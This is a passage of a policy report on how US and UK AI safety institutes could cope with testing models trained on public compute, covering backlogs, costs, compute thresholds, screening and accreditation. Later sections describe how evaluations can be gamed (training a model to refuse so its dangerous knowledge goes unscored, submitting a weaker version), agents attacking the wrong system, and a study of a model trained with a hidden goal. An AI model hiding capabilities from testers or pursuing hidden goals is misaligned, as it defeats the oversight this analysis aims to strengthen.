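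He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. If the cap stayed low, a larger budget would pay for more computing and contractors but few extra specialists. The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and receive more authority. A separate draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have CAISI license outside auditors. There appears to be no record of a full House vote on the bill to establish CAISI in law.

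At the same session the committee voted 29 to 0 for another Obernolte bill, which would put NAIRR into law. The committee could therefore both write a testing condition into NAIRR's statute and set the budget limit for the centre that would have to do the testing.

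## How large is the gap, and what would it cost to close it?

The number of models that need a test, divided by an institute's throughput (the number of evaluations it completes in a year), gives the years of work those models create. If each year's projects create more than a year of work, the institute's backlog grows.

CAISI's 40 evaluations in about 21 months come to 23 a year. For AISI, 15 a year is a reasonable estimate. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that it had evaluated over 30 models in just over two years by the end of 2025, which is about 14 a year. AISI tested more in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the eight models that public sources name for 2026 come to only about 11 a year.

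| Projects | Share that need a test | Tests | CAISI, 23 a year | AISI, 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | All | 800 | 35 years | 53 years |
| 800 | 1 in 10 | 80 | 3.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 800 | 1 in 100 | 8 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 10,000 | All | 10,000 | 435 years | 667 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 43 years | 67 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.3 years | 6.7 years |

The table assumes that each project produces one model, that a university model takes as long to test as the institute's average model, that no model needs a retest, and that the institute has no other work. The 800 projects are the ones NAIRR had supported by September 2026, after nearly three years. No programme has promised 10,000 projects a year, which is more than thirty times NAIRR's current rate.

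The table also counts all 40 CAISI evaluations as full ones, though many were probably lighter. If CAISI completes ten full evaluations a year, the middle of the earlier estimate, its figures more than double. Testing 1% of 10,000 projects would then take ten years.

The share of projects that need a test matters far more than the choice of institute. By the earlier estimate, between none and 18 of 500 projects a year, or at most 3.6%, would release a model that could add to a serious danger. At that upper limit, NAIRR's 300 projects a year would produce 11 models to test and the AIRR's 200 would produce 7. Each institute would need almost half a year to test its own country's models. If the AIRR grew to 4,000 projects a year and the share stayed the same, AISI would have 144 models to test each year, which is nearly ten years of work.

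### Why queues form before an institute is full

Developers don't release models at regular intervals. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. University projects bunch together too, because allocations expire on fixed dates and conferences have deadlines. Testers can't use a quiet month to evaluate models that don't exist yet, so a busy month creates a backlog that lasts into the next one.

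Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a formula for the simplest case. It assumes that models arrive at random, that test lengths vary widely, and that one team takes the models in order:

average wait = average test time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of testing capacity in use. At 50%, a model waits the length of one test before its own test starts. The wait rises to four tests at 80%, nine at 90% and nineteen at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

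If AISI can complete 15 evaluations a year, each takes about three and a half weeks, and the eleven frontier models a year already take up 73% of its capacity. The formula gives an average wait of nine or ten weeks. Two university models a year would raise that to 22 weeks, a third would raise it to nearly a year, and a fourth would fill the remaining capacity.

In practice, frontier models don't wait nine weeks. AISI published results for Mythos Preview six days after its announcement, so its staff must plan around expected releases, borrow colleagues or shorten tests. The delay would therefore fall on the university models. Suppose AISI always tested the next frontier model before any university model. A version of the queueing formula that includes priorities then gives an average wait of 11 weeks for frontier models and more than a year and a half for the two university models, which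 is longer than most doctoral students could wait to publish.

More realistic assumptions shorten the waits but don't remove them. If every test took exactly the same time, the average wait would be half as long. Sharing one queue among several teams helps less. When three teams each take eight weeks per model and are busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 22 weeks, compared with 24 weeks if all the staff worked on one model at a time and finished it three times as fast.

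An institute must keep some capacity free to meet deadlines. At 23 evaluations a year, CAISI takes about 16 days per test. The average wait and test together fit into the 30-day window of the president's June order only if CAISI is busy less than 47% of the time, which means accepting about 11 models a year instead of 23. It isn't clear how many models CAISI accepts now. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is confidential and that neither side has to disclose who takes part.

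### What the extra tests would cost

A full evaluation takes an estimated 16 to 50 staff-weeks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the full cost of a technical post at CAISI is about $350,000 a year, or $7,600 for each of 46 working weeks. At AISI a staff-week costs about £4,700.

| Programme | Tests a year | Testers needed | Labour cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
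| NAIRR at 300 projects | 11 | 4–12 | $1.3–4.2 million |
| AIRR at 200 projects | 7 | 2–8 | £0.5–1.6 million |
| AIRR at 4,000 projects | 144 | 50–157 | £11–34 million |
| 10,000 American projects | 100 | 35–109 | $12–38 million |

The first three rows use the upper limit of 3.6%, and the last uses 1%. The costs exclude sorting through models to find these ones, building new tests and keeping spare capacity. A service with a handful of testers would need nearly twice the staff to keep waits short, while a large one would need proportionally less spare capacity because many teams could take work from the same queue.

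Closing today's gap would therefore be cheap. Even after doubling, the American cost is at most about $8 million a year, though that is most of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. If AISI's additional £120 million covers three years, it provides £40 million a year. That is enough for the AIRR at 4,000 projects only if AISI spends nearly all of it on university models.

### The plans to enlarge CAISI

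The published proposals for CAISI are much larger because they cover everything the government has asked it to do. After the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of two versions. A "limited" CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An "equipped" one would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

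Of the $84 million, $52 million would pay for four kinds of work, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. The other $32 million covers management, support staff, overheads, outside contractors and computing. The plan sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million. These rates imply about 57 staff for the limited version and about 185 for the equipped version. CAISI now has perhaps 30 to 40.

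At $350,000 a post, $13.7 million pays for 39 people. If half of them did only full evaluations, they would complete 18 to 56 a year, compared with 6 to 15 now. That would probably be enough for NAIRR's 11 models, but not for the 100 that 10,000 projects could produce. The plan also has no budget line for testing university models, so those models would have to share evaluators with Chinese models and new American ones.

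The president's 2027 request is $27 million by the institute's count, close to the cost of the limited version. The House bill that would establish CAISI in law authorises $20 million a year, less than either version would cost.

Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop. His withdrawn amendment, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), doesn't break that sum down. He and Trahan had proposed the same amount for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 in a discussion draft on 4 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The figure is a political estimate, though it falls within the range of $67 million to $155 million a year in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. That proposal also includes $155 million to $275 million in set-up costs for an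 enlarged centre with its own high-security computing facilities. Most university models wouldn't need such facilities, since their developers intend to publish the weights.

Leaders of both parties on the House science committee support more money. According to Roll Call, the Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for Obernolte's amendment. But the spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft on 12 November.

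The administration could act without Congress. According to the Institute for Progress, about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion main research account is flexible, so the agency's leaders could move some of that money to CAISI. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for services. The institute calls such purchases a stopgap that would not fund even a limited CAISI. They would work better for NAIRR, because the National Science Foundation could pay for the tests its own projects require for a few million dollars.

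### Whether the institutes could hire enough people

AISI took three years to build up about 100 technical staff, an average of 33 a year. At that pace, hiring the 50 to 157 testers needed for an AIRR of 4,000 projects would take 1.5 to nearly 5 years, even if AISI filled no other roles and nobody left.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government for less than industry salaries, which gives some reason for optimism. But checking a university's fine-tuned chemistry model may appeal less to such people than testing an unreleased frontier model.

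In the United States, the Institute for Progress based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and expects that senior researchers will need higher salaries under special pay rules. It hopes to save labour by having engineers build the tests first and then run the evaluations, because a finished test can last for years. That lifespan looks optimistic for frontier models, since two of them solved AISI's Zero Energy range sooner than its builders had predicted. The plan is more plausible for university models, which could be given tests that are no longer used on frontier models.

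### Fees from the developers

The best-studied way to enlarge a testing agency without relying entirely on taxpayers is to charge user fees, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay the agency to review their applications, and in return it has accepted deadlines. At first it had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and $573,500 in 2004, with waivers for small firms. By 2002, fees covered 47% of the $347.6 million cost of reviewing drugs.

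Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, measured the law's effect on approval times using 662 approvals from 1979 onwards. Approval times were already falling before 1992, so the study used a regression to estimate what would have happened if that trend had continued, allowing for the type of drug and whether it had priority. The average time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. By their estimate, it would have fallen to 20.4 months without the law, so the law accounts for about six of the ten months. Most of the gain came in the first five years.

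Extra staff probably explain much of the improvement. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The amount of money mattered much more than whether it came from companies or from Congress. But a Cato Institute analysis found little evidence that the FDA's budget had affected delays before the fees began, and it describes a rival view that the fees worked by changing what officials were rewarded for.

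But the Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* found that a similar fee law for medical devices had no significant effect on review times, which had already been improving for a decade. For drugs, the FDA generally met its review targets, but only 14% of standard drugs won approval within 12 months during the first five years, because the agency often responded with a list of deficiencies that the company had to correct. An AI institute could likewise deliver its findings on time and still have to retest the fixed model months later.

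The FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs may also have caused some harm. However, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. Approving a language model faster would rarely have benefits on that scale.

If fees covered the same 47% of the budget of an equipped CAISI, they would raise about $39 million a year, or $8 million from each of the five developers that have testing agreements with it. The companies could easily afford this. But a drug company pays because it can't sell a drug without approval, while an AI company can release a model that neither institute has tested. A compulsory fee would need a new law, and a fee for a voluntary test would give companies another reason to skip it.

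Testing fees would raise little new money from public compute. Most of its users are academics whose costs the state already pays, so charging them would move money from a research budget to a testing budget. A fee could still be useful if the agency funding the compute paid it, because that agency creates the testing work and would then have to budget for it.

Fees also raise a question of independence, as voluntary contributions already do. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new biosecurity work, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory itself. Companies can withdraw credits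 whenever they like, which they couldn't do with a fee set by Congress or Parliament.

### Reserving part of each allocation

Officials could hold back a small part of every allocation for testing. Running a model takes only the two prediction operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to process the 142 million tokens of the smaller cyber screening. Running a model usually uses the processors less efficiently than training it. At an assumed 10% utilisation, the screening takes about 55 GPU-hours. The full set of capture-the-flag tasks would take at most 125 times as long, or about 6,900 GPU-hours.

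If 1% of each project's computing time were reserved for testing, the smallest AIRR project, with 10,000 GPU-hours, would have 100 for testing, enough for the screening. A project with a million GPU-hours would have 10,000, enough for the full set. Pooled across Isambard-AI, 1% comes to about 480,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for nearly 70 full sets. Few researchers would notice the loss, and the institute wouldn't have to rent processors or wait for its own.

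Compute is a small part of the cost, however. The Institute for Progress sets aside only 8% of staff and overhead costs for it, and AISI already has priority access to the AIRR. Reserved hours would keep a project from using up its allocation before the test, but someone would still have to run the test and read the results.

### Sharing the work

The Institute for Progress expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which would reduce the number of specialists CAISI has to hire. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have such specialists, and some of these laboratories run the public supercomputers. A laboratory could use CAISI's methods to test the models trained on its own machine, though it would then be checking its own users. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support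 the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory for the Commerce Department, which has a role in nearly two-fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations. A new laboratory would take years to staff and would recruit from the same small pool as CAISI.

Foreign institutes could help too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and Britain helped set up many of them. Sharing tests of unreleased commercial models has proved difficult, as the White House's reported request in September showed. Open-weight models from universities don't have this problem, because any institute can download them and check another's results. Shared work would also save the most on these models. If one institute published a thorough evaluation of a popular base model, the others could test only what each fine-tuned version adds.

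The institutes would first have to agree on prompts and token limits, and even then a government might not trust a foreign result it had to act on. CAISI has also published little since June, so others would now find it hard to reuse its work.

### Letting AI run the tests

Software can already do part of the testing. Scale AI ran about 30 leading models on DualChem, its chemistry benchmark, which is more than either institute evaluates in a year. Building the benchmark took much longer, because experts wrote the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later, according to FedScoop.

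Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their capabilities. Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs the AI company Axiomatic AI, wants public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks, in which a program confirms that each step follows logically from the last. His example is the set of new mathematical results that an OpenAI system produced in 2026, with proofs that others could check independently. The method works well when a program can verify the answer, as in many mathematics and coding tasks. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model gave a novice dangerous help with a pathogen.

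Agents are also hard to grade automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss serious mistakes along the way, so someone has to examine every step. According to the Institute for Progress, evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. Language models can read those pages faster, but people would still have to sort whatever the models flagged, as AISI's engineers did after the search of their own cloud systems.

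Based on the earlier breakdown of a full evaluation, if AI agents did three-quarters of the work of running tests, elicitation, analysis and retesting, the total would fall from between 16 and 50 staff-weeks to between 7 and 23. People would still arrange access, check security and attack the safeguards. The same staff could then test slightly more than twice as many models. Even if those four automated steps took no staff time, the same staff could test only about four times as many models as without automation. That would be enough for the models that NAIRR and the AIRR produce now, but with 4,000 projects the AIRR alone could still send AISI more than twice as many models as AISI could test.

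The institutes would also have to check the automated evaluators. A model that examines another version of itself may share its blind spots, and an agent with the tools to attack a system can attack the wrong one, as AISI's agents did in July. Using agents to test agents would require the containment and monitoring AISI has since introduced, so some of the labour saved would go into supervision.

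## Can sorting models by compute or capability reduce the load?

Tiering means sorting models into classes that receive more or less testing. It could save more work than fees, shared tests or automation, because most models trained on public compute are harmless and an institute learns little by examining them. But the sorting has to rely on information that takes much less work to collect than running a test. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly sorted models by training compute.

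### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the same figure in the text as amended in July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and the developer of a model above it can try to prove that the model doesn't belong in the class.

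The EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models, 10^25 FLOP, may not last. In July 2025, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies. In spring 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can change it without new legislation.

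The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure to decide which models count as general-purpose at all. A model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It raised the figure after a public consultation because the models below 10^23 FLOP that its draft would have covered came from academics and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. Many university releases may escape the Act anyway, since its duties start when someone supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity", though that can include giving a model away.

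Under a third EU rule, the European Commission treats a team that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. If the team can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for one without. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

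The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislators wanted to spare smaller companies, but they also wrote that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future.

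New York copied most of California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research, and also Empire AI, the public-private partnership that provides the state's public compute to researchers.

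Among the laws described here, the only threshold aimed at biology no longer applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

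The table converts each threshold into hours on H100-class chips, at the 35% utilisation assumed earlier for public machines.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Status | H100-hours | Public compute that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines, general-purpose models | In use, not binding | 79,000 | The larger AIRR awards |
| 10^23 | US order, biological models | Revoked in January 2025 | 79,000 | The larger AIRR awards |
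| A third of the original's compute | EU guidelines, modified models | In use, not binding | 1.7 million for Apertus | No current AIRR award, for Apertus |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | In force | 7.9 million | All of Isambard-AI for 61 days |
| 10^26 | California | In force | 79 million | All of Solstice for about a month |
| 10^26 | New York | From January 2027 | 79 million | As above, if no exemption applies |

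None of these laws requires developers to submit models to AISI or CAISI, but a testing condition could use their thresholds. A rule that covered only models above 10^25 FLOP would add no tests from ordinary NAIRR or AIRR projects. At 10^23 FLOP, the three UKRI calls described earlier could produce between 8 and about 165 qualifying projects, compared with the roughly 15 evaluations AISI completes a year. The number would depend on how UKRI divided the hours and whether each project used its whole award on one run.

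### The case for compute

Officials can learn how much compute a model will use before the model exists. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training ends. Officials who run a public compute programme know even earlier, because they grant the computing hours.

Someone other than the developer can also check the compute figure, because the software that schedules jobs on a supercomputer records how many processors each project used and for how long. When a company trains a model on its own machines, the Commission has to start from the company's estimate, and it accepts an error of up to 30%.

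Compute is a rough guide to the ability of a model trained from scratch. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" but prefers it to a list of abilities that every small developer would have to test for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but argues against using it to decide which safety measures a model needs.

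### What compute misses

That advice assumes that the filter will pick out dangerous models, and on public machines it often won't. A team that modified Apertus with a million-hour AIRR award would still use too little compute to become the provider of the modified model under the EU's one-third rule. The 33-hour fine-tuning run described earlier falls short of that threshold by a factor of 50,000.

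Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, poses a similar problem because it transfers some of the stronger model's ability with little compute. For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning produced by one of Google's models. On competition mathematics, the result beat o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model released only months before, by up to 27%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. That is roughly 9 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less than the lowest version of the EU's threshold for modified models.

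When the European Commission measures a distilled model's training compute, it counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the stronger model it was distilled from. New York's original law went further by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. That clause would have missed cheap academic distillations such as s1 anyway, so a testing condition on public compute would need a clause without the cost floor to catch them.

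The s1 model also owed part of its score to longer reasoning at run time. Its accuracy rose when the researchers made it continue instead of stopping early. AISI has found the same effect in cyber tasks, where larger token budgets raise success rates. Training compute doesn't measure how much compute a user will later use to run the model.

A biology model can be large by academic standards and still fall outside all the current thresholds. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released with open weights in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, over twenty times the threshold in the revoked order. Evo 2 generates DNA rather than text or images, so it doesn't meet the EU's test for a general-purpose model. California's and New York's laws cover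 only models trained on broad data for general use. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but no threshold required them to.

Algorithms are also improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later, a third of what a million-hour AIRR award can supply.

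In the European debate, France and Germany want a higher threshold because the frontier has moved, which makes sense for singling out the most advanced models. But a testing condition on public compute is meant to catch models that can help someone build a weapon. For that purpose the threshold should fall every year, since the weapon gets no harder to build.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that any fixed compute threshold will fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. She prefers thresholds that move with the frontier, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would at least keep the testing load steady. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. With a threshold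 at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, they expect only 14 to 16 new models a year. That is close to AISI's present throughput, and almost none of those models would come from a university.

### Letting a screening test decide

Sorting by capability avoids these problems because it measures what the model can do, however the team built it. The institute gives every model a short screening test and fully evaluates those that score above a set threshold. The NSA already sorts commercial models this way, using its secret hacking benchmark.

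Its weakness appears when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 10,000 models include 10 dangerous ones, and the screen catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

10 × 0.90 = 9 real cases

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms

Only about 1 in 56 of the flagged models is dangerous, and AISI would need 34 years to examine them all at 15 evaluations a year. If the screen wrongly flagged only 0.1% of safe models, there would be 10 false alarms and 19 flagged models in total. If they did nothing else, CAISI could evaluate all 19 in ten months at its best-known pace, and AISI could do so in about 15 months. The screen would miss one dangerous model at either false-alarm rate.

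An institute could cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% by raising the score at which it flags a model, but the test would then catch only about four of the ten dangerous models instead of nine. This estimate assumes that the scores of harmless and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width. The institute needs a better test or a second one. Giving the 509 models flagged at the original score a separate test with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% detection rate would leave 25 false alarms and 8 real cases, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. That is more likely if the second test uses private questions.

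Screening 10,000 models at one to five staff-days each would also occupy between 43 and 217 people for a year, which is more than CAISI's entire staff. Full automation could sharply reduce this work for models in a standard format, but staff would still have to handle the ones that didn't load. The institutes therefore need a quicker way to exclude most projects before any testing.

### Field, release and base model

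Application forms for public compute can collect the information needed to sort models, and the simplest thing to ask about is the model's field. A model that identifies crop pests needs no security test, while one fine-tuned on virology papers probably does. The institute can also use the answer to decide which experts to involve. Sorting by field works less well for general skills, since a better coding assistant may also be better at hacking.

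Release matters because nobody can withdraw published weights. Few people can misuse a model that stays in the laboratory, and if the public can reach it only through a website, the team can add safeguards or shut it down. Below the systemic-risk threshold, however, the AI Act frees providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, on the reasoning that publishing weights and usage information already makes a model transparent. Transparency is a good reason to require less paperwork, but it doesn't reduce the danger that the model will help someone do harm. Sorting models by release also rewards researchers for keeping them private when public funders want them shared.

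The best alternative to sorting models by compute is to sort them by the strength of their base model. A fine-tuned version of a small model from three years ago is unlikely to give anyone a dangerous new ability, while one built on the strongest current open model starts only months behind the commercial frontier. The institutes could publish a list of strong base models and update it every few months, and applicants would only have to check whether theirs was on it. Thorough tests of the listed models would provide baselines for their fine-tuned versions.

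### One combined rule

Officials could use compute where it works, for models trained from scratch, and other information for the rest:

1. A team that won't release a model outside its own group declares this and needs no test. Giving the public access through a website counts as release.
2. A team that will release one submits it for screening if the base model is on the institutes' list, if the training data concern biology, chemistry or hacking, or if the team trained it from scratch with more than 10^23 FLOP.
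3. The institute fully evaluates a fine-tuned model that does clearly better than its base on dangerous tasks, and a new model that does better than the open models it has already examined. Anything trained with more than 10^25 FLOP skips the screening and goes straight to a full evaluation.
4. A biologist reviews models that can't hold a conversation, such as those that write DNA.

The table shows the estimated load for the low and high numbers of releases given earlier, assuming that half of the releases meet a condition for screening and that every dangerous one is in that half. The screen catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

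| | 500 projects, low | 500 projects, high | 4,300 projects, low | 4,300 projects, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models released | 25 | 180 | 215 | 1,550 |
| Models screened | 13 | 90 | 108 | 775 |
| Dangerous models flagged | 0 or 1 | 16 | 4 | 139 |
| Harmless models flagged | 1 | 4 | 5 | 31 |
| Full evaluations | 1 or 2 | 20 | 9 | 170 |

The 4,300 projects are NAIRR's current 300 a year plus 4,000 from an AIRR twenty times its current size. Reviews of biology models would add to these figures, as would reviews of any models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though there may be no models that large.

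At today's size, even the high case adds 20 full evaluations a year. The two institutes together complete about 38 a year, counting CAISI's lighter ones. The extra 20 would take between 7 and 22 full-time testers, and screening 90 models would take two people at most. The institutes would need more staff to do this on top of their existing work, but far fewer than if they tested all 180.

Tiering stops helping in the last column because most of the 170 evaluations there are of dangerous models, which no sorting rule should remove. The rarer dangerous models are, the more work tiering saves, but nobody has measured how rare they are among academic models. The NSF and UKRI could find out by running the rule for a year before deciding how many testers to pay for.

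### Ways around the tiers

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. A team that wanted to train a model with 10^25 FLOP could divide the run among eight AIRR awards of a million hours each, saving the weights at the end of one and loading them at the start of the next. Two teams could split the run under different names, or one team could do half the training on rented cloud computers. The laws partly address this. California and New York count the compute used for later modifications toward the total, and the European Commission also counts compute that went into weights a developer merges or builds on.

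Public programmes would also need to count compute per model instead of per allocation. Each team could submit a hash of its starting weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If it matched the hash of another project's final weights, officials would add the two projects' compute. A team could defeat this check by making a trivial change to the weights, so officials would also have to ask where the weights came from. The programme's own records would not cover training done elsewhere.

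Developers also have some discretion in estimating compute. In one worked example, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation. A developer that assumed 35% would report 30% less compute for the same run. The guidelines require only that, in the developer's best judgement, the true figure lie within 30% of the estimate, so a run of 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP could be reported as 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. On a public machine, officials can prevent this by fixing the utilisation figure themselves or by setting the threshold in GPU-hours.

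The revenue test in the two state laws would be a bigger loophole in a testing condition for public compute. A start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model on a public machine such as Solstice and avoid the heaviest duties, even though public money had paid for the training. New York's definition of a developer also covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a public agency that trained its own model would seem to fall outside it.

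Capability tiers are harder to cheat than compute tiers, but teams could still do it. A team could train its model to refuse dangerous questions, which would lower its score without removing the knowledge, so testers have to count refusals separately from wrong answers. A team could also pass the screening with a less capable version, then fine-tune it further on rented processors before publishing. Officials could detect this by comparing the hash of the published weights with that of the version the institute tested, but only after the release.

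### Checking what users declare

The operator of a public machine can verify how many GPU-hours a job used, but its logs don't show what the job was computing. A climate simulation and a language model training run can use the same number of processors for the same time. The operator therefore relies on the applicant to declare the base model, the training data and the release plan.

The EU has begun to test how well such declarations work. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August. More than 30 went to companies that had not published the required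 summaries of their training data, so even firms with legal departments don't always declare what they should. Companies can be fined for misleading answers.

Neither AISI nor CAISI has comparable powers, but the agencies that grant compute can check a sample of projects and cut off those that lied. If 10 of 500 projects made a false declaration, checking 50 at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and would find one on average. Checking projects with odd usage patterns should work better. For instance, a project might claim to be studying an existing model but keep 256 processors busy for three weeks. The auditor would compare the logs with the application and ask for the training script, which takes hours, while a full evaluation takes weeks.

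Honest mistakes will probably be more common than lies. A biologist may not know that the model a student downloaded is on the institutes' list, or that a dataset includes work on dangerous pathogens. So the form should ask for the exact name of the base model and dataset, and leave the judgement about risk to someone who knows the list. If the supercomputing centre makes that judgement, it will be assessing its own users, while its funders will probably measure its success by how much research it supports.

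## Can accredited outside evaluators do part of the testing?

Governments could pay outside evaluators to do some of the testing that the institutes lack the staff to do. An accredited evaluator is one that a recognised authority has checked for competence and independence. Many countries rely on accredited laboratories to test drinking water, electrical goods and building materials. Most of the system needed to accredit evaluators of AI models does not exist yet.

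### How accreditation works

Accreditation starts with a written standard that describes what a competent testing body does. For laboratories this is usually ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff, equipment, records and the reporting of uncertainty. An accrediting body then assesses each laboratory against the standard. Britain has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The United States has several accrediting bodies, including the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which is part of NIST.

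The assessors inspect the laboratory and watch its staff at work. They also look at proficiency checks, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare their answers. A laboratory that satisfies them receives a scope, which lists the tests it may carry out under its accreditation. Accreditation to test water for lead doesn't cover testing it for bacteria. UKAS normally makes a surveillance visit every year and repeats the whole assessment every four years. It can suspend or withdraw accreditation if the work gets worse.

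A proficiency check for AI evaluators would need models with hidden properties that the examiner already knows. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find that goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. An accrediting body could test evaluators in the same way, using models that hide a dangerous skill.

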